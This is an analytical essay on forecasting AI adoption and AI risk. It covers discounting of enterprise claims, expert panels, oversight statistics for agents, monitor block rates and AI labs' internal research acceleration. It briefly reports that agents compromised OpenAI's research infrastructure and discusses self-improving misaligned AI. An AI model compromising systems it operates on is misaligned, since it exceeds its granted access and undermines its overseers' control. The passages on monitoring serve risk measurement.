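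Reported time savings also look large next to his forecast. According to AI CERTs, RPS economists estimated from their August 2025 survey that saved time could have raised productivity by 1.3 percent. The estimate depends on workers judging their savings correctly and turning the saved time into output. Most executives had seen no effect on productivity, so some of the saved time probably did not become output.

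Finally, the formula uses exposure to predict where adoption will happen. In the St. Louis Fed's task data, exposure scores explain only 7 to 44 percent of the variation in adoption between tasks, depending on the score. Clerical work tends to have less adoption than its exposure scores would predict. If workers mainly adopt AI for tasks where it saves more than average, multiplying three averages gives a result that is too low, for the same reason as in the stage method.

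### What forecasting panels expect

A forecaster can start from a panel that has already weighed adoption claims instead of discounting them directly. Murphy and colleagues run one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) at the Forecasting Research Institute, with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations. The last column below extends the RPS trend from November 2024 to May 2026, using a logistic curve with a slope of about 0.3 per year and a ceiling of 100 percent.

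| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | Median expert, 2025 | Measured or implied by the trend |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4% | About 6% |
| End of 2027 | 8% | About 10% |
| End of 2030 | 18% | About 21% |

The first forecast was too low. The RPS put the share at 5.7 percent in August 2025, according to AI CERTs, and at 6.3 percent the following spring. But the panel had seen a 2024 baseline of 2 percent, which the survey's economists later revised to 4.1 percent. From the 2 percent baseline, the median expert expected the share to double in a little over a year. Measured from the revised baseline, it rose by about half. The panel therefore overestimated growth, and most of the error in its forecast level came from the low baseline.

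A quarter of the experts gave a central forecast for 2030 below 9 percent, and a quarter gave one above 30 percent. The general public's median was 10 percent. Some people who gave low forecasts pointed to jobs with little use for generative AI, such as plumbing and bartending. Others expected AI to finish its part of a task so fast that assisted hours would stay low even as its effects grew, which is a fair criticism of the measure.

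A play-money market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, has a median just under 10 percent, close to the trend. Few people have traded on it, and it still implies a 14 percent chance that the share will be below 5 percent, which would require a substantial fall from the current level.

Panels' forecasts of what AI can do have a longer record and have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) underestimated progress on three earlier AI benchmarks. On a hard coding test, the median expert forecast for 2026 was 14 percent, when the best score had already reached 33 percent. These results don't justify raising an adoption forecast by the same amount, because a model can pass a test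 years before companies reorganise work around it.

Karger and colleagues separated AI's capabilities from its adoption by describing three capability scenarios and telling respondents that adoption could lag behind. Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet their growth forecasts stayed close to historical trends, partly because they expected slow adoption. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth was over how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive.

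State of AI Report, an annual review that makes predictions for the following year and later grades them itself, offers a rough comparison. In the 2018 to 2024 editions, its predictions about adoption, products and company behaviour scored 75 percent, against 38 percent for those about investment. These self-graded scores suggest that predictions about adoption can do well over one year.

### Discounting too much

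The stage method multiplies four inputs, so caution at each stage compounds. If a forecaster sets every input 20 percent too low to be safe, the result is 59 percent too low (1 − 0.8⁴). It's better to use central estimates at every stage and express the caution in the forecast's range.

Double discounting, or subtracting the same loss twice, often happens when a claim has already passed a stage. Wipro had already deployed its 50,000 Copilot licences when Microsoft announced them, so the chance of reaching production was 1. Applying the discount for every stage would have predicted 12,000 active users, about an eighth of the number who were active each month half a year later. Wipro is a showcase customer, and monthly use is an easier test than weekly use, but neither explains such a large error.

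Another input can also already include the loss. The 46 percent abandonment rate covers everything up to broad adoption, so a forecaster who uses it for the chance of production shouldn't also lower the survival rate for projects abandoned before broad adoption. A national rate of AI use already includes people whose employers gave them no tool, so applying it to licence holders counts that lack of access twice.

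A discount can also simply go out of date, as one based on Copilot's seat count in January 2026 would have done within months.

Hidden use by staff is a different problem, because no announcement includes it. HR Grapevine (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which 40 percent of employees said their organisation had not implemented AI and 23 percent didn't know, which leaves 37 percent who said it had. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* reports that 45 percent of employees used AI at work in Gallup's August 2025 survey. So at least 8 percent of employees used AI but either said their employer hadn't introduced it or didn't know. Some of them may have had an official tool without knowing it.

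Larger estimates of hidden AI use call for caution. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* mentions a news report that nearly half of US employees use banned AI tools at work. Gallup found that only 50 percent used AI at work at all in early 2026. If both figures were right, nearly every employee who uses AI at work would be using banned tools.

An official rollout adds fewer AI users than its user count suggests if some staff were already using AI unofficially. Suppose 10,000 of company X's 50,000 staff already use chatbots on personal accounts. The company introduces its own tool and gets 12,000 active users, 6,000 of whom switched from a personal account. The number of staff using AI has then risen by only 6,000, to 16,000. A productivity forecast should use the 6,000, while an estimate of how many people an AI fault or leak could affect should use the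 16,000.

The stage method's forecast of 1,200 full-time equivalents therefore covers only one tool. A workforce of 50,000 that used AI as much as the average US worker did in mid-2026 would already have 3,150 full-time equivalents of AI-assisted work before its employer announced a deployment.

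## Forecasting the uses of AI that matter for risk

An estimate of AI-assisted working time helps forecast productivity but is much less useful for forecasting risk. Software that drafts emails for half of all office workers may do less harm than software that moves money at a few banks. Harm may depend on what AI systems can do without approval, what they can access, and whether a few people or organisations use them very intensively, and an average adoption rate measures none of these.

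### What 10 million accounts leave out

By 21 October 2026, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). They signed up within a month and a half, but they are still only about 2.6 percent of the two countries' population.

Suppose that 1 percent of 10 million agent accounts can spend money without anyone approving each purchase:

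10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 accounts.

Meta's figure doesn't show whether the real share for Muse is 0.1 percent (10,000 accounts) or 20 percent (2 million accounts). It also leaves out spending limits. If 100,000 accounts could each spend $500 before their owners noticed, a fault that affected all of them would put $50 million at risk, compared with $2 million if the limit were $20.

The usual adjustment for inactive accounts can mislead here. If nine in ten of 10 million accounts are idle, only 1 million are in use. But people who let an agent spend money are probably among its most enthusiastic users, so the estimate of 100,000 such people may barely change. An idle account may also stay connected to its owner's email or bank card, and an attacker could still exploit that connection.

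The number of accounts may hardly matter for deliberate misuse. One group running thousands of agents could do more damage than a million people booking restaurants, yet it might count as a single customer. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its policies, but that estimate doesn't show how many customers there were.

### Authority and oversight in practice

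Some of the most detailed public data on what agents are allowed to do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers about a million actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 80 percent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the actions, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

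Risk depends less on these reassuring averages than on how many actions were both irreversible and unsupervised. If the two properties were unrelated, the share would be 0.27 × 0.008, or about 0.2 percent. It could range from zero, if people check every irreversible action, to 0.8 percent, or 8 million in a billion actions, if they check none.

The way the properties combine gives some reason to worry. Humans were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

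Forecasters who track only averages can also miss changes in extreme use. In late 2025, the median stretch of work between stops in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stayed at around 45 seconds. Over the same months, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so at least some were still watching what it did.

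Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see whether customers reviewed the results later. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. The data are almost a year old, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so today's shares may be quite different.

### AI companies' own use

AI companies can adopt their own products without a procurement process or sales contract, and can use new versions before they go on sale. Their internal use therefore needs its own forecast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, was nearly universal inside the company, including among staff whose job isn't writing software, but lower and more uneven outside. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), its average lawyer or recruiter now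 produces more than 85 percent of their AI output with Codex.

The table's most recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), and the earlier ones from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The November figures are as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

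| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without human help, tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| The same, 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Success at monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Success at writing code that runs and serves models | | 25% |
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays (8 hours) per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

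*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that spending by the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Even the median comes to about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days, more than five times the spending per employee at the median firm in Ramp's top 1 percent.

The median quadrupled in about two months, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last long, because another year of it would bring the median to nearly $10 million per researcher per day.

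Anthropic measures how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI puts the share at 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the slope is at least

[ln(0.26/0.74) − ln(0.01/0.99)] / 0.5 ≈ 7 per year,

about 14 times the slope of the current BTOS series. The two curves measure different things, but the contrast is large enough to show why a national adoption rate can't stand in for use inside a laboratory.

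Two readings are too few to establish a curve. If this curve held, Claude would have led about two-thirds of the work by November, so the next published figure will be a good test of it. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the laboratory works. If the 26 percent that Claude led had taken no human time and nothing else had changed, the same staff could have done 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as much work. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest.

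### Discounting a developer's report on itself

AI developers have reasons to exaggerate their progress to impress investors and recruits, and reasons to play it down to avoid alarming regulators about rapid automation of AI research. Forecasters may therefore need to adjust developers' claims up or down.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader who discounted the public claim further would have moved away from Anthropic's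 own best estimate.

It's useful to ask how a developer obtained each number. Logs of running time measure activity fairly reliably, but not useful work. Spending figures need more careful interpretation, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models. The $2,400 figure shows how much the median researcher uses the models, not what that use cost OpenAI.

Success rates depend on who chose the tasks and who judged the results. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 20 to 60 percent of the work, overall success rises from 36 to 57 percent even though the agents haven't improved. Repeating a fixed set of tasks would distinguish improvements in the agents from improvements in how people delegate to them.

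In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the November estimate was made the same way and a quarter of outcomes were uncertain, the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks could be from about 35 to 60 percent.

The September report also announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. These claims can both be true, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition includes no success rate. Like "deploying to 50,000 staff", the announcement must be made more specific before anyone can check it.

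Estimates of speed-ups are the hardest to judge. METR (2026), in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly. Experiments can instead underestimate speed-ups. In a METR (2026) trial that required developers to do some work without AI, more of them declined to take part, which probably made the measured speed-up too low.

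Outside assessments help, but they have limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

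Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's access also depends on the companies' goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of four developers in which any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Still, METR does disagree with developers in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

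A forecaster should therefore accept logs as evidence that the activity took place, put a wide range around success rates, and use a range from an outside source for speed-ups where one exists.

### Does slow adoption limit the danger?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that how quickly AI affects the world will depend on diffusion rather than invention. Before a new capability has much effect, someone has to turn it into a product and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be especially slow in safety-critical work, where errors can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. They cite Epic's sepsis model as an example of such errors. They also distinguish capability from power. A system may be able to do something dangerous, but people still decide what it controls, and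 slow adoption gives them time to learn.

The record in health care supports part of this. AI scribes spread quickly but gained little authority, because a doctor checks each note. The sepsis model fits less well. Hundreds of hospitals installed it before outside researchers had shown how often it failed. Caution about safety didn't stop those hospitals from installing it, though doctors who ignored its alerts limited its influence.

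The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, focuses on research inside AI laboratories. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, one company can make much more capable systems before hospitals or banks change how they work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human ones. The harms the group fears, such as a misaligned system improving itself or a foreign government stealing one, don't require wide adoption.

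METR's assessment was their biggest single source. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which gives roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the historical pace.

Using the 1.4 that METR got by including other laboratories would give a result of about 1.3. The forecast also assumes that gains on well-defined tasks carry over to research in general. Extrapolating from staff's own reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028 instead, but Lifland and colleagues warn that those reports may be too optimistic.

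The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario, later revised to 75 percent. At those rates, an event forecast for ten months away would arrive three to five months late. But in August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration that the group now infers for November. Automatically adding a delay to the group's forecasts would ignore this underestimate.

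Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that require organisations to hand over authority to AI, such as accidents in power grids or hospitals. It is weaker for harms that start inside an AI laboratory, because these can occur without any outside organisation adopting the technology. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training.

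The more basic disagreement is whether AI can take over the parts of research that are hard to specify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, reports that leading agents perform poorly on such work. It leaves open whether this will delay self-improving AI, and accepts that returns could be dramatic if the bottlenecks are easy to resolve. OpenAI's researchers also criticised agents' judgement, but credited Codex with key insights for training the company's latest model. Agents' progress on open-ended research would be better evidence on this question than another year of Census figures.

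### What an enterprise retreat can tell a forecaster

| Claim | Does a retreat bear on it? |
|---|---|
| AI will soon do most of this kind of work | Yes, especially if similar companies also pull out |
| A shared fault could disrupt many organisations | Yes, if they switched the system off; not if they only changed staffing plans, as Klarna did |
| AI can do the task at all | A little, since cost or poor integration can also end a project |
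| AI companies can afford much more computing power | Indirectly, if enough customers leave to reduce revenue |
| AI is speeding up research inside laboratories | Hardly at all |
| A small group could use AI to cause serious harm | No |

Revenue links the two kinds of diffusion. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding, although they prefer measured gains in programmers' speed. A broad fall in business spending on AI would therefore matter even to someone who cares only about laboratories, though a single cancelled trial, such as McDonald's ending its test in about 100 restaurants, would not.

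Growing adoption is also limited evidence about risk. If the BTOS adoption rate reached 50 percent because small firms had started using chatbots to write advertisements, the risk from agents with access to payment systems might not change.

### Better measures

Most of the quantities that matter have published data, but the data for each usually come from one developer. The oversight figures for Anthropic's own agents come from IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

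| Measure | Published data | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted | 80% of customers' agent actions had an apparent safeguard (early 2026) | Share of accounts that can spend, delete or publish without approval |
| Length of unsupervised work | One in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes (January 2026) | The same percentile today, for several products |
| Share of actions reviewed | A human appeared to be involved in 73% of customers' agent actions; at Anthropic, people get about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week | Review rates for irreversible actions |
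| Incident reports | Individual disclosures, such as OpenAI's in July | Counts by severity, per million actions |
| Concentration of use | OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher used about 12 times as much as the median (August 2026) | Share of all agent activity that comes from the top 0.1% of customers |

A task's length can mean how long it would take a person or how long an agent spends on it. A task that would take a person eight hours may take an agent 20 minutes. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This shows that people were delegating larger jobs, but it doesn't show how long the agents ran unsupervised.

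Review rates are also easy to misread. Anthropic's automatic monitor checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 across over a billion decisions. A lower rate next year could mean safer agents or a monitor that misses more, and Anthropic would need to test the monitor with planted violations to tell which. People see only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that a second monitor flags afterwards. That may be enough if the monitor ranks the transcripts well, but the review rate doesn't measure how well it ranks them.

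Incident reports are the weakest of the five. Public databases rely heavily on news stories, which favour dramatic cases, and companies that look harder for problems will find more of them. The count could also rise only because use has risen, so a forecast of harm needs both the number of incidents and the rate per action. If agents take ten times as many actions and incidents triple, the rate falls by 70 percent, but there are still three times as many incidents.
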